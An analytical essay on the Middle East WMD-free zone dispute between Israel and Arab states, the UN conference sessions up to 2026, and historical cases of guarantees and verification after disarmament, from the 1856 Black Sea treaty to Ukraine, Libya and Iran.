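Israel would have to give up what may be its last defence in return for promises under treaties its enemies have broken. Iraq, Libya, Syria and Iran were all NPT members when inspectors found undeclared nuclear work. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, but its government kept using chemical weapons. By November 2024, the organisation that enforces the convention had resolved only 7 of the 26 problems it had found with Syria's declarations, according to the United Nations' *Middle East Zone Free of Nuclear, Other Mass-Destruction Weapons More Urgent*.

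Israel is also small enough that losing a single conventional war could destroy it, and several states in the region do not recognise it. A promise of non-use from the five nuclear-weapon states would barely reduce this danger, since none of them threatens Israel (g in the participation test would be close to zero). In its 2015 paper, Israel asked for direct talks on the whole range of threats, with every decision made by consensus. The United States had gone further in 2012, calling a "comprehensive and durable peace" and full compliance by every state in the region "essential precursors" of a zone. Europe's history gives this position some support, because NATO's short-range nuclear weapons left Germany only after the Soviet conventional threat had gone.

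The Arab states can reply that they have already done their part. They have renounced nuclear weapons under the NPT and agreed to make that permanent. Egypt made peace with Israel in 1979 and ratified the NPT two years later. Jordan made peace in 1994, and the United Arab Emirates, Bahrain and Morocco established relations in 2020. None of this brought Israel closer to joining. In 2002 the Arab League offered Israel normal relations with all its members if Israel withdrew from the territories it had occupied in 1967, so the peace that Israel requires depends partly on its own choices. If disarmament must wait for peace with everyone, the most hostile government in the region can also postpone it forever. And Israel's nuclear monopoly gives its rivals a reason to seek the bomb, which makes peace harder to reach the longer disarmament is delayed.

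Most countries vote for the Arab position, but their votes have not changed Israel's policy. The 2025 resolution on the zone passed the General Assembly by 173 votes to 3. A companion text that called on Israel to join the NPT passed by 145 to 6, with 30 abstentions. In September 2026 the IAEA's members adopted Egypt's annual resolution on safeguards in the Middle East by 112 votes to none, according to Sada El-Balad's *انتصار دبلوماسي .. «الطاقة الذرية» تعتمد القرار المصري بشأن ضمانات المنشآت النووية*.

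Each side wants the other to act first as a guarantee of its own safety, and each has a sound reason. Israel wants hostility to end before it disarms, because a new government could withdraw recognition faster than Israel could rebuild its arsenal. The Arab states want Israel to disarm before they commit to their own restraint and grant full recognition, because they would then have little left to offer in exchange for disarmament.

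Suppose, with invented figures, that each side loses 3 by taking its own step and gains 5 if the other side takes its step. Going first then makes sense only for a side that sees at least a 60 per cent chance that the other will follow. If both sides put that chance at 40 per cent, neither will act, even though each would gain 2 if both did.

Dividing the exchange into smaller steps can help. With five equal parts, the first mover risks only 0.6 at a time, and a partner that stops after the first part saves 0.6 but forfeits four further exchanges worth 0.4 each. The incentive to continue disappears at the last step, giving up the final warheads, which is also the step that matters most. The talks of the early 1990s broke down over this step. Israel was willing to take small steps without discussing the last one, and Egypt feared that they would become a substitute for it.

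The dispute over order may also hide a simpler one about whether each side wants a treaty. Israel might want to keep its weapons even in a peaceful region, as France and Britain have done, and a condition that nobody expects to be met would let it avoid the question. Arab governments gain diplomatically from a process that embarrasses Israel every year, whether or not it produces a treaty. Neither suspicion can be tested until one side makes an offer that meets the other's stated terms.

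### What the UN conference has settled

The conference's 24 members are the 22 states of the Arab League, Iran and Israel. It has met every November since 2019, except in 2020 because of the pandemic. Israel has never attended. The General Assembly invited the five nuclear-weapon states as observers, and all but the United States have attended.

Members have set out a good deal of common ground in their reports, always on the understanding that it does not bind them in later negotiations, but they have not drafted a treaty.

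| Subject | Common ground | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| Banned activities | No development, possession, stationing or use of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons | Definitions, and whether duties should differ by type of weapon |
| Other treaties | All members should join the NPT and the chemical and biological weapons conventions before they conclude the zone treaty | Whether the zone treaty should take effect only after every member has ratified it |
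| Nuclear inspections | A central role for existing IAEA safeguards | Whether to require the Additional Protocol, and who would monitor the dismantling of weapons |
| Biological weapons | A complete ban | Whether to create inspections, which the global convention lacks |
| Security assurances | A binding protocol for the five nuclear-weapon states, without conditions or reservations | Whether to involve nuclear-armed states outside the NPT, and how to check compliance |
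| Disputes | Consultation and clarification before any court | Whether a new body should send fact-finding missions |

Members discussed security assurances at length in November 2025. According to the United Nations' *Report of the Conference on the Establishment of a Middle East Zone* (2025), they want the nuclear-weapon states to give an irrevocable and unconditional promise of non-use, without reservations or interpretations. No existing zone has obtained this from all five powers. ASEAN held out for similar terms and still has no signatures from any of the five. The members knew this because they had invited a Malaysian official to brief them on that treaty. Some members also want to approach nuclear-armed states outside both the region and the NPT, including India and Pakistan.

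Such a protocol would not cover the weapons that worry the members most. Israel is not one of the five nuclear-weapon states, so its arsenal would disappear only if it joined the zone and disarmed. A promise not to use nuclear weapons also would not have covered the conventional attacks that the United States and Israel made on Iran in 2025 and 2026. In 2023, one delegation suggested that the treaty itself should ban physical attacks and cyberattacks on peaceful nuclear facilities. The African treaty already bans armed attacks on them.

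The members disagree about how much access inspectors should have to verify the treaty. Some regard the Additional Protocol, which allows wider inspections, as essential. Many stress that it is voluntary, and one view in 2023 was that the treaty should require nothing beyond ordinary safeguards. Inspectors' access matters a great deal to Israel, whose main complaint about the NPT is that its members have cheated. One proposal in 2024 was for the IAEA and experienced states to help design a way of monitoring nuclear disarmament before the treaty takes effect. Existing zones offer little guidance on this, because almost none of their members had a weapon to dismantle.

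The members have also agreed on terms that reflect their own position in the dispute over whether peace or disarmament should come first. In 2021 one delegation argued that the treaty should have no link to the Middle East peace process. In 2023 the members agreed that a state must join the NPT as a non-nuclear-weapon party, and comply with it fully, before it can join the zone. The NPT recognises as nuclear-weapon states only those that tested a weapon before 1967, so Israel would have to disarm to meet this condition. It would then have to negotiate its guarantees after giving up the arsenal that gave it leverage.

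Another proposal from the same session could have softened this. The treaty would take effect 90 days after every member had ratified both it and the three global treaties. Israel could then wait to sign the NPT until all its neighbours had committed themselves, and everyone's duties would begin together. This would work only if the members dropped the demand that Israel join the NPT first.

### What the two absences mean

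Israel would have a veto if it attended, because the region's states take all decisions by consensus, which was one of the conditions Israel set in 2015. But attending would also mean accepting terms that the General Assembly chose without its agreement, which make a weapons treaty the goal and leave no separate place for conventional threats or recognition. Consensus is easier to reach without Israel, but less useful. Much of the progress since 2019 concerns subjects on which Arab states and Iran already agreed, and Israel could reopen all of it if it joined.

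The region's other states could sign a treaty without Israel, as most of Latin America did without waiting for Argentina and Brazil. That might reassure Gulf states about Iran, especially if it brought stricter inspections. But these states have already renounced nuclear weapons, so they would be taking on more obligations while Israel kept its arsenal. Egypt would also have to end its refusal to join the Chemical Weapons Convention, and that refusal is one of the few things it still has to bargain with.

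The American absence creates a different problem because the United States is the outside power with the most influence over Israel and would have to ratify any protocol on non-use. It also sponsored the 1995 resolution that gives the conference its mandate. In 2024 and 2025 the members asked their presidents to seek the Secretary-General's help in getting both absent governments to attend.

### The NPT conference and the seventh session in 2026

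The NPT's members met in New York for four weeks in the spring of 2026. The meeting's president, the Vietnamese diplomat Do Hung Viet, cut the draft outcome from 13 pages to 8 and dropped several disputed subjects, including North Korea's weapons. One paragraph was still in brackets, which diplomats use to mark text not yet agreed. *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (Elbahtimy, 2026) reproduces that paragraph, which expressed "serious concern" about breaches of safeguards agreements and ended by saying that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons.

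*2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) cites diplomats who said that the American delegation insisted on naming Iran. Iran refused, and objected to the removal of an earlier passage condemning the attacks on its nuclear facilities. On 22 May Viet announced that there was no consensus and did not put the text forward for adoption. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), the United States then tried to save the section on improving future reviews as a separate decision, but Russia and China opposed this. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) reports that Iran also blocked it. Elbahtimy thinks that other disputes could also have prevented agreement on the draft, which had become so weak that many of the treaty's usual supporters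 no longer cared much about it.

The 2015 review conference failed because of disagreement over the zone. This time the dispute was about Iran's compliance, and it gave both sides of the older dispute new evidence. Israel could point out that decades of NPT membership had not settled the doubts about Iran. Iran could answer that two nuclear-armed states, one of them outside the treaty, had bombed safeguarded facilities. The Arab states got no new commitment from the sponsors of the 1995 resolution, and the next review conference is not due until 2031.

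Oman chaired the seventh session of the UN conference from 16 to 20 November 2026, after three preparatory meetings on the treaty's obligations, prohibitions, declarations and verification. Al-Manar (2026), Hezbollah's television channel, reported that at the opening the session's president, Omar Al Kathiri, again invited the absent states to join, and UN Deputy Secretary-General Amina Mohammed urged governments to look for common ground.

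Iran's envoy, Gholamhossein Darzi, told the session that Western double standards and Israel's refusal to join the NPT were the main obstacles to a zone, according to ABNA24, an Iranian news agency. He wanted the conference to condemn the American and Israeli attacks explicitly. He also condemned neighbouring countries for providing territory and bases for those attacks, and defended Iran's strikes on American bases in the region as self-defence.

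Kuwait's ambassador, Tareq Al-Bannai, described the secrecy around Israel's nuclear capabilities and the unanswered questions about Iran's programme as dangers that reinforce each other. He also condemned Iranian attacks on Kuwait, other Gulf states and Jordan, in a speech that Kuwait News' *دولة الكويت* reported. A year earlier the members had jointly condemned Israel's attacks on Iran and several Arab countries. Now Iran, which was also at the session, had attacked some of the other members, so even a treaty without Israel would have to overcome a security dispute among them. By early December the UN did not appear to have published a report of the session.

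## Have guarantees held after a state or region disarmed?

Other governments share Israel's doubt that promises can replace weapons. The record of guarantees after disarmament starts with the Crimean War, and much of it is discouraging. In three older cases, treaties demilitarised a region by banning fortifications, bases or troops there. In three recent cases, a state gave up weapons or a programme that might have produced them.

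| Case | What the state gave up | The promise and its form | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black Sea, 1856 | Russian and Ottoman fleets and naval arsenals | Ratified treaties, with three powers guaranteeing the Ottoman Empire | Russia renounced the ban in 1870 and no guarantor fought |
| Rhineland, 1919 and 1925 | German troops and forts; French plans for a frontier on the Rhine | Two guarantee treaties that never took effect, then the ratified Locarno Treaty | German troops returned in 1936 and no guarantor fought |
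| Åland Islands, 1921 | Finnish forts and peacetime garrisons | Ratified convention, enforced through the League of Nations | Still in force |
| Ukraine, 1994 | Soviet nuclear warheads on its territory | Memorandum that took effect on signature | Russia attacked in 2014 and 2022 |
| Libya, 2003 | Nuclear equipment, chemical weapons, longer-range missiles | Public statements, with no promise of defence | NATO bombed Libya in 2011 and the regime fell |
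| Iran, 2015 | Most of its enriched uranium and about two-thirds of its centrifuges | Political agreement on sanctions, with no promise not to attack | The United States left in 2018; Israel and the United States attacked in 2025 and 2026 |

### The Black Sea, 1856 to 1871

The Treaty of Paris, which ended the Crimean War in March 1856, closed the Black Sea to warships and barred Russia and the Ottoman Empire from keeping naval arsenals on its shores. Each could keep only ten small vessels there for coastal duties. The formal limits were the same for both, but the Ottomans could keep a fleet in the Mediterranean and send it into the Black Sea during a war, while Russia's nearest fleet was in the Baltic.

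The defeated Russians received nothing for this beyond the Ottomans' matching restraint, but all the signatories promised to respect the Ottomans' independence and territory. In April 1856, Britain, France and Austria signed a second treaty in which they guaranteed both "jointly and severally" and agreed to treat any breach of the peace terms as a cause for war.

Russia waited to renounce the Black Sea clauses until France, one of the three guarantors, was losing a war with Prussia. On 31 October 1870, during the siege of Paris, the Russian chancellor, Alexander Gorchakov, announced that Russia no longer considered itself bound by the clauses. Austria would not fight over them, and Britain would not fight alone. A conference in London early in 1871 declared that no state could free itself from a treaty without the other parties' consent, and the other parties then agreed to release Russia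 from the clauses. None of the three guarantors went to war to defend the Ottoman Empire when Russia invaded it in 1877.

Russia kept to the ban for fourteen years, and nobody attacked its exposed southern coast in that time. The guarantee failed the neighbour it was meant to protect because the guarantors' interests had changed since 1856.

### The Rhineland, 1919 to 1936

French generals wanted a permanent military frontier on the Rhine after the First World War. The prime minister, Georges Clemenceau, gave this up in exchange for a temporary Allied occupation, a demilitarised zone, and two treaties in which Britain and the United States promised to help France against an unprovoked German attack. The zone covered all German land west of the Rhine and a strip 50 kilometres wide east of it. The British treaty would take effect only if the American one did. The US Senate rejected the Treaty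 of Versailles and never voted on the guarantee, so France lost both promises after it had made its concession.

In January 1923, France and Belgium occupied the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial district, because Germany had fallen behind on reparations. The German army, limited to 100,000 men, could not resist. Of the older cases, this is the clearest example of states using a rival's disarmament to coerce it.

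The Locarno Treaty of 1925 addressed both countries' fears. Germany, France and Belgium promised not to attack one another, Germany accepted the demilitarised zone again, this time voluntarily, and Britain and Italy promised to help whichever side was the victim of a breach. France did not occupy the Ruhr again. But the treaty had two weaknesses. The League of Nations Council ordinarily had to find a violation before anyone acted, and in flagrant cases each guarantor judged for itself whether immediate action was required. And because Britain had guaranteed both sides, it could hardly plan a joint defence with one of them.

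The last Allied occupation troops left the Rhineland in June 1930, five years ahead of schedule. On 7 March 1936 Hitler sent roughly 20,000 soldiers into the demilitarised zone there, citing a new French pact with the Soviet Union. Italy was then under League sanctions for invading Ethiopia and had no wish to help. French commanders said they would need a large mobilisation to drive the Germans out, and the caretaker government in Paris would not order one without Britain. Many in Britain felt the Germans were only entering their own territory. On 19 March the League Council found Germany in breach, but no action followed.

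Britain did renew its promise to defend France, and British troops were fighting beside the French when Germany invaded in May 1940. Britain thus kept the part of its commitment that concerned its own survival but gave up the part that protected the demilitarized Rhineland. By the time of the invasion, Germany had fortified its western border, which made it much harder for France to threaten an attack on behalf of its allies in the east.

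### The Åland Islands, 1921 to the present

The Åland Islands lie in the Baltic between Finland and Sweden. British and French guns destroyed a Russian fortress there during the Crimean War, and the peace of 1856 forbade Russia to rebuild it. After Finland became independent, Sweden claimed the islands, whose people speak Swedish. According to *Why Norway and Finland Should Preserve Two of Europe's Most Important Demilitarized Zones* (Peifer, 2026), the League of Nations awarded them to Finland in 1921 and persuaded Sweden to accept this by offering the islanders cultural autonomy. Sweden also gained from a ban on fortifications so close to Stockholm.

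Ten governments signed the *Convention respecting the Non-Fortification and Neutralisation of the Aaland Islands* (1921), but Soviet Russia did not. The convention bars Finland from fortifying the islands or stationing troops there in peacetime, though Finland may defend them itself if someone attacks. Its guarantee was Article 7, which let any signatory ask the League Council to decide on measures to uphold the convention or repel a violation, as the historian Munch-Petersen explains.

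Finland sent troops to the Åland Islands during its wars with the Soviet Union between 1939 and 1944 and withdrew them afterwards. No foreign army landed. The League of Nations dissolved in 1946, so the ban has lasted eighty years longer than the body that was supposed to enforce it. It probably lasted because it suited every neighbour. Finland gave up little, since its army was close by, and both Sweden and the Soviet Union preferred unarmed islands to islands held by another country's forces. A treaty of 1940 also gave the Soviet Union a consulate in the islands' capital, Mariehamn, with the right to monitor demilitarisation.

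Finland joined NATO in 2023, which gave Åland a much stronger guarantee than the League's and started an argument about whether the ban still makes sense. Verkkouutiset's *Asiantuntija muutti mielensä Ahvenanmaasta* reports that the analyst Henri Vanhanen, who used to support the ban, now wants Finland to consider ending it together with its allies. Vanhanen worries that Russia could use special forces or seize a port without crossing the threshold of open war. Vanhanen also doubts that demilitarising the islands would win much support if it were first proposed today. Peifer replies that Finland can already defend the islands from nearby, so garrisons would add little, while abandoning the treaty would give Russia a propaganda victory and weaken a small state's reputation for keeping agreements.

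The consulate is the more immediate issue. According to Defence24's *Russian consul to leave Åland* (2026), the current consul's departure has renewed calls to close the consulate. In a survey in March 2026, 59 per cent of the islanders favoured closing it and 73 per cent wanted to keep the islands demilitarised. Finland's foreign ministry concluded in 2023 that it had no legally certain way to end the relevant parts of the 1940 treaty. In 1998, Russia offered to close the consulate to save money, but Finland refused because it feared that Russia would use new negotiations to demand wider inspection powers.

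### Ukraine and the Budapest Memorandum

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Ukraine had about 1,900 strategic warheads on its soil and several thousand shorter-range ones, which went to Russia by May 1992. Moscow kept the launch codes, but Ukraine had authority over the units that guarded the weapons and could probably have prevented a launch. Its engineers had built some of the missiles, so in time they might have found a way around the codes. But Ukraine had no plants to maintain or replace the warheads, and intercontinental missiles built to reach America were poorly suited to targets in nearby Russia. Ukraine therefore mainly gave up a valuable chance to develop a deterrent, and the bargaining power that came with it, rather than a working arsenal.

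In return it received payment in money and reactor fuel, and a set of written promises from Russia, Britain and the United States. The *Memorandum on security assurances in connection with Ukraine's accession to the Treaty* (1994), usually known as the Budapest Memorandum, fits on two pages. The three powers undertook

- to respect Ukraine's independence, sovereignty and "existing borders";
- to "refrain from the threat or use of force" against it, and from economic coercion;
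- to seek Security Council action if Ukraine suffered or faced aggression "in which nuclear weapons are used";
- not to use nuclear weapons against it, unless it attacked them or their allies together with a nuclear-weapon state; and
- to "consult" if a question arose about these commitments.

The Budapest Memorandum does not commit any signatory to defend Ukraine, and it sets no penalty for a breach. Euromaidan Press (2014) notes that Kyiv did not get the guarantees it had demanded. In its title, the English text uses the word "assurances", while the equally valid Ukrainian and Russian texts use the ordinary word for guarantees. The memorandum took effect on signature, without ratification by any parliament, and Ukraine registered it with the United Nations only in October 2014.

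By then Russia had annexed Crimea and was backing an armed revolt in the east. Ukraine asked for the consultations it was entitled to, but Russia did not attend. In February 2022 Russia invaded the whole country. It vetoed Security Council resolutions on both occasions. According to the United Nations' *Summary record of the 4th meeting* (2022), France and Germany said at the NPT conference that August that Russia had broken the memorandum. Russia's delegate answered that Ukraine's authorities and the countries that had supported the "coup d'état" of 2014 had broken it first. The memorandum has no clause that releases a party from its duties because Ukraine has changed its government.

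Giovannini (2022), in *Negative Security Assurances After Russia's Invasion of Ukraine*, treats the invasion as evidence against negative security assurances in general, which is a little too broad. Russia has threatened to use nuclear weapons but has not used them. It broke its promise in the Budapest Memorandum to respect Ukraine's borders and refrain from force, which the UN Charter already required of it. Britain and the United States kept their promises because those promises required so little of them. The weapons they have since sent to Ukraine go well beyond what they promised in the memorandum. Giovannini wants negative assurances tied to trade deals and to veto rights in the Security Council, but concedes that this would probably not have stopped the invasion.

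### What Ukraine is being offered now

Ukraine is asking for the things it failed to get in 1994, above all a written statement of who would do what if Russia attacked again. The most detailed offer so far comes from the Coalition of the Willing, a group of mainly European states led by France, Germany and Britain. In the Coalition of the Willing's *Paris Declaration* (2026) of 6 January, its members said they were ready to commit to five measures once a ceasefire took effect:

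- a share in an American-led system for monitoring the ceasefire
- long-term military aid
- a multinational force in Ukraine
- binding commitments to respond to a new Russian attack, possibly by military means
- closer defence cooperation

Reuters' *US backs security guarantees for Ukraine at summit of Kyiv's allies* (2026) reported that the United States had backed the coalition's guarantees for the first time. But European Pravda's *US commitment to aid Kyiv against renewed Russian aggression removed* (2026) found that the final declaration omitted a phrase from the draft committing the United States to support the multinational force if it was attacked. The final version mentions only "proposed" American support, and the United States is not formally a party to it.

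The United States has since discussed a guarantee modelled on Article 5 of the NATO treaty, which treats an attack on one member as an attack on all. In late November, The Kyiv Independent's *US rules out troops, military bases in Ukraine under post-war security guarantees* (2026) reported that American negotiators had privately excluded sending troops or setting up bases. President Volodymyr Zelensky told allies he did not understand what the commitment would mean without troops or bases. He also wants it to last for decades, well beyond the present administration. Russia calls foreign troops in Ukraine a "legitimate target", and the American secretary of state, Marco Rubio, has said that any guarantee must be acceptable to Russia.

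Jared Kushner, one of the two American envoys, added another condition on 22 November. According to Fakti.bg's *Kushner Proposes Guarantees for Ukraine, but No Automatic Protection*, he wrote that President Trump would approve a guarantee only if the wider European settlement made it very unlikely that the guarantee would be needed. Every guarantor hopes for that, and a convincing guarantee itself makes an attack less likely. But if Washington will promise help only where it expects no attack, Moscow may conclude that Washington would not keep its promise if an attack came.

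Several proposals also involve demilitarised areas. A 28-point American plan of November 2025 would have had Ukraine withdraw from the part of the Donetsk region it still held, which would have become a demilitarised buffer that other countries recognised as Russian. Meduza's *The U.S. proposes a demilitarized zone in Donbas* (2026) reports that by October 2026 the Americans were proposing a demilitarised zone in Donbas, the eastern region that includes Donetsk, along with investment and European Union membership if Ukraine gave up its bid to join NATO. In The New Voice of Ukraine's *U.S. proposed demilitarized zones in Donbas and on Kinburn Spit* (2026), Zelensky describes one version that would cover both sides of the front line, and another for part of a sandy Black Sea peninsula that could remain under Ukrainian control. Ukraine was ready to discuss the peninsula as a compromise.

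A zone on both sides of the line would be matching restraint, but a zone only on the Ukrainian side would make Ukraine give up its most heavily fortified towns in a single step, much like ceding the mountain pass in Powell's account of bargaining. Vladimir Putin has said he will stop fighting if Ukraine hands over all of Donbas, but senior Ukrainian officials do not believe him, according to The Irish Times' *Donald Trump shelves plans for business deals with Russia* (2026). The Rhineland is also a warning, because German troops entered that zone in a morning and the guarantors took twelve days to agree that this was a breach.

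The talks have become more specific since then. On 30 November, Zelensky discussed particular provisions with the commander of American forces in Europe for the first time (Curran, *Jared Kushner blasted for taking nearly 2 years to brief senate*, 2026). The next day, Kushner told reporters that the United States hoped to share the security proposals with Russia "very soon" (The Kyiv Independent, *Trump's Ukraine negotiators face bipartisan pushback during closed-door Senate briefing*, 2026). On 2 December, NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, said that the United States would take part in the guarantees, but he did not say what it would commit to (UNN, *Security Guarantees for Ukraine*, 2026). No government had signed a guarantee treaty by then.

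### Libya

In December 2003, after nine months of secret talks with Britain and the United States, Muammar Gaddafi's government in Libya announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles. It had bought a bomb design and centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, from the smuggling network of the Pakistani scientist Abdul Qadeer Khan. Much of the equipment was still in crates. Libya was years away from a nuclear weapon, but it had about 25 tonnes of mustard gas.

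George W. Bush and Tony Blair welcomed Libya's decision to disarm and promised better relations, which followed within a few years. Neither promised to leave the regime in place. In a joint letter of June 2006, Britain promised to seek Security Council action if another state attacked Libya with chemical or biological weapons, a pledge nearly as narrow as the one in the Budapest Memorandum.

Libyans rose against Gaddafi in February 2011. In March, as his forces advanced on the rebel city of Benghazi, the Security Council authorised force to protect civilians. NATO's air strikes helped the rebels win, and rebel fighters killed Gaddafi in October. Britain and the United States broke no written promise, but they helped overthrow a government they had rewarded for disarming. Within days of the first strikes, North Korea's foreign ministry described Libya's disarmament as a trick to make the country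 easier to invade.

A finished nuclear weapon might well have deterred NATO from intervening in Libya. But to have one by 2011, Libya would have had to assemble its centrifuges and learn to run them while under sanctions and with Western intelligence already inside its supply network. Libya still had some mustard gas that it had not yet destroyed, but this did not deter NATO.

### Iran

The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action of July 2015 only partially disarmed Iran. Iran shipped out most of its enriched uranium, removed about two-thirds of its centrifuges and accepted wider inspections, but it kept the right to enrich uranium to 3.67 per cent, a level suitable for power reactors. The five nuclear-weapon states and Germany promised relief from sanctions. The Security Council endorsed the deal, but the Obama administration treated it as a political commitment and never sent it to the Senate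 as a treaty. None of the parties promised not to attack Iran, and Israel, the state most likely to do so, was not a party.

Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018 and restored American sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping within the deal's limits. Iran complied for another year and then exceeded the limits one by one. By 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 per cent, close to the 90 per cent or so normally used in weapons, and had ended the deal's wider inspections. By June 2025 it had more than 400 kilograms of the 60 per cent uranium, enough for nine or ten weapons if enriched further.

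On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement because it had not explained nuclear material at undeclared sites. Israel attacked the next day, and American aircraft bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. After an eight-month ceasefire, the United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026.

Iranian officials can fairly say that the United States broke the nuclear deal while Iran was complying with it. The military attacks are harder to blame on disarmament. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites when its stockpile of enriched uranium was largest, after it had abandoned the deal's limits but before it had a weapon. Supporters of the attacks blame the deal itself, because it left Iran with the skills and machines to rebuild its stockpile quickly and many of its limits were due to expire.

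### Does disarmament invite attack?

None of the three states often cited together as proof that a state should never give up the bomb, Ukraine, Libya and Iran, had a nuclear weapon it could fire, so none is a direct test. Ukraine comes closest, and its case should worry other governments most. If Ukraine had gained control of its warheads, it might have deterred the invasion. But trying to gain control might have provoked a Russian attack in the 1990s, while Ukraine's engineers were still working on the codes and Western governments were treating it as an outlaw.

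Other disarmed states have fared better. Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up Soviet warheads in return for almost identical memoranda, and nobody has invaded them. South Africa dismantled six finished bombs, and nobody has attacked it since. But these states already faced less danger, and South Africa disarmed partly because its wars with its neighbours were ending, so their experience is weak evidence of what a threatened state should expect. In 2008 Russia invaded Georgia, which had made no such bargain with it.

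A state may be in the most danger when it is partway to a weapon. Suppose a country's chance of being attacked each year is 2 per cent with no nuclear programme, 10 per cent when it is close to a bomb, and 1 per cent once it has an arsenal (these figures are invented). A country close to a bomb could then cut its risk by 8 percentage points by giving up the programme, even without a guarantee. Finishing the bomb would cut the risk by 9 points, but only if the country got through the dangerous months before the weapon was ready. Iran stayed close to a bomb for years, while North Korea managed to build one, partly because its ability to shell Seoul helped deter an attack in the meantime.

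A government that fears an invasion by a nuclear-armed neighbour whatever it does would read these figures differently, and would find little reassurance in the record. The promise to Ukraine failed completely, broken by one of the three states that had made it.

### What makes a promise costlier to break?

Without **ratification**, a guarantee may never take effect, or may not outlast the government that made it. France lost its American guarantee in 1919 because the Senate never approved it, and Trump could leave the unratified Iran deal by announcing it and signing a memorandum. But the guarantors of 1856 and 1925 had ratified their treaties and still did not fight. Trump also took the United States out of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which the Senate had approved. Congressional approval of a guarantee for Ukraine would therefore make it harder to cancel quietly, but would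 not ensure that anyone sent help.

Troops on the ground have a better record. Germany did not move soldiers into the Rhineland while Allied forces were there, because it would have had to fight them. A guarantor can hardly ignore an attack on its own soldiers. Russia refuses to accept foreign troops in Ukraine but seems more relaxed about a written promise, which suggests that it sees the same difference. However, troops can leave, as the Allies left the Rhineland five years early. The host also has to trust them, since the occupation of the Ruhr started from territory that Allied troops already held.

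Guarantors avoid automatic duties because these would remove their chance to reconsider. Britain could decide in 1936 whether the breach required action. Even NATO's Article 5 leaves each member to choose the action it considers necessary, though joint commands and forces stationed near the border make inaction harder. The most automatic clause in any of the six cases protected the powers dealing with the state that accepted limits, rather than that state. Under the Iran deal, UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so no permanent member could veto their return. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025, and the sanctions returned within about a month. Iran had no comparable remedy when the United States left the deal.

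Several guarantors are safer than one only if each is willing to act without the others. If three powers each have an independent 50 per cent chance of keeping their word, the chance that at least one helps is 1 − 0.5<sup>3</sup>, or 87.5 per cent. If each will act only when the other two do, the chance of any help falls to 0.5<sup>3</sup>, or 12.5 per cent. The treaty of April 1856 legally bound each guarantor to act even if the others did not, but in practice each would act only with the others. Britain's promise of 1919 was openly conditional on America's. European governments have offered to lead the force in Ukraine, but they have not yet settled which of them would send troops or what those troops would do if Russia attacked. If they would deploy only with American backing, the United States would in effect be Ukraine's only guarantor.

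## How is the absence of a weapon from a region verified?

A guarantor cannot stop a breach unless it learns of it in time. In March 1936 France and Britain knew within hours that German troops had entered the Rhineland, but by then the breach was complete. Modern safeguards agreements therefore aim at "timely detection", which requires that

delay before detection + time needed to respond < time needed for breakout

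Breakout is a state's rapid move from compliance to possession of the banned weapon. The response window is the time from when breakout is detected to when it is complete. If a state needs twelve months to build a bomb and inspectors notice after two, other governments have ten months for diplomacy, sanctions or military preparations. They would have only one week if the state needed three weeks and inspectors noticed after two weeks.

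Inspectors keep track of a region's plutonium and enriched uranium rather than searching for nuclear bombs, which are small and easy to hide. Every nuclear bomb needs at least one of these materials, and both are hard to produce.

### Quantities and deadlines

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the form a bomb needs. Enrichment raises that share, and uranium counts as highly enriched at 20 per cent or more. The IAEA measures diversion in "significant quantities", each roughly the amount of material from which a state might be able to make a bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture.

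| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb components | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials in compounds such as oxides | As above | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in used reactor fuel | As above | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20 per cent | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

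The manufacturing times assume that the state has already built and tested everything else it needs, including the bomb's non-nuclear parts. According to the IAEA's 2001 glossary, the detection goals apply where the agency has not yet concluded that a state has no undeclared nuclear material. The agency can allow more time for detection in other states.

Suppose a state keeps 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched oxide and needs three weeks to turn it into weapon components. Inspectors visit on 1 June and 1 July. If the state removes the oxide on 2 June, it finishes on 23 June, eight days before the inspectors discover the loss. If it waits until 20 June, they discover the loss ten days before it finishes. A state that planned to cheat would choose the earlier date. With low-enriched uranium, which takes at least three months to convert, the same monthly visits would give other governments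 about two months to respond even in the worst case.

Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, judged the shortest manufacturing time realistic because Los Alamos shaped the last uranium parts of the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less in 1945. Cochran was therefore puzzled that the detection goal for the same material was a month. Cochran thought both periods were far too short for diplomacy, since the IAEA's staff could hardly write a report for its board in that time, let alone get the matter to the Security Council. Cochran also considered the significant quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium about eight times too large, because a skilled state can make a small bomb with much less.

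Few states have the secret workshops that the IAEA assumes in its figures, so most would need longer. But more frequent visits are of limited help if a state holds material that is days away from use in a weapon. Limiting what it may hold lengthens the response window more. The negotiators of the 2015 Iran deal therefore capped Iran's enrichment and stockpile to keep it about a year away from having enough material for one bomb.

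In Iran, both the limits and the inspection visits have now ended. Based on the estimate in the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), Iran's stockpile of 60 per cent enriched uranium contained up to 265 kilograms of uranium-235 in June 2025, more than ten significant quantities. After Israel's attack that month, the IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and Iran then passed a law suspending cooperation. On 30 July the agency reminded Iran that the monthly inspection of this material was overdue, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025).

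Murphy (2026) reported from Vienna on 19 November, in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, that inspectors had still not returned to the bombed sites nearly sixteen months later. In the previous quarter, they had inspected only the undamaged Bushehr power station. Satellite images from early 2026 showed vehicles coming and going at the tunnels in Isfahan where Iran had stored some of the enriched uranium, but did not show what they were carrying.

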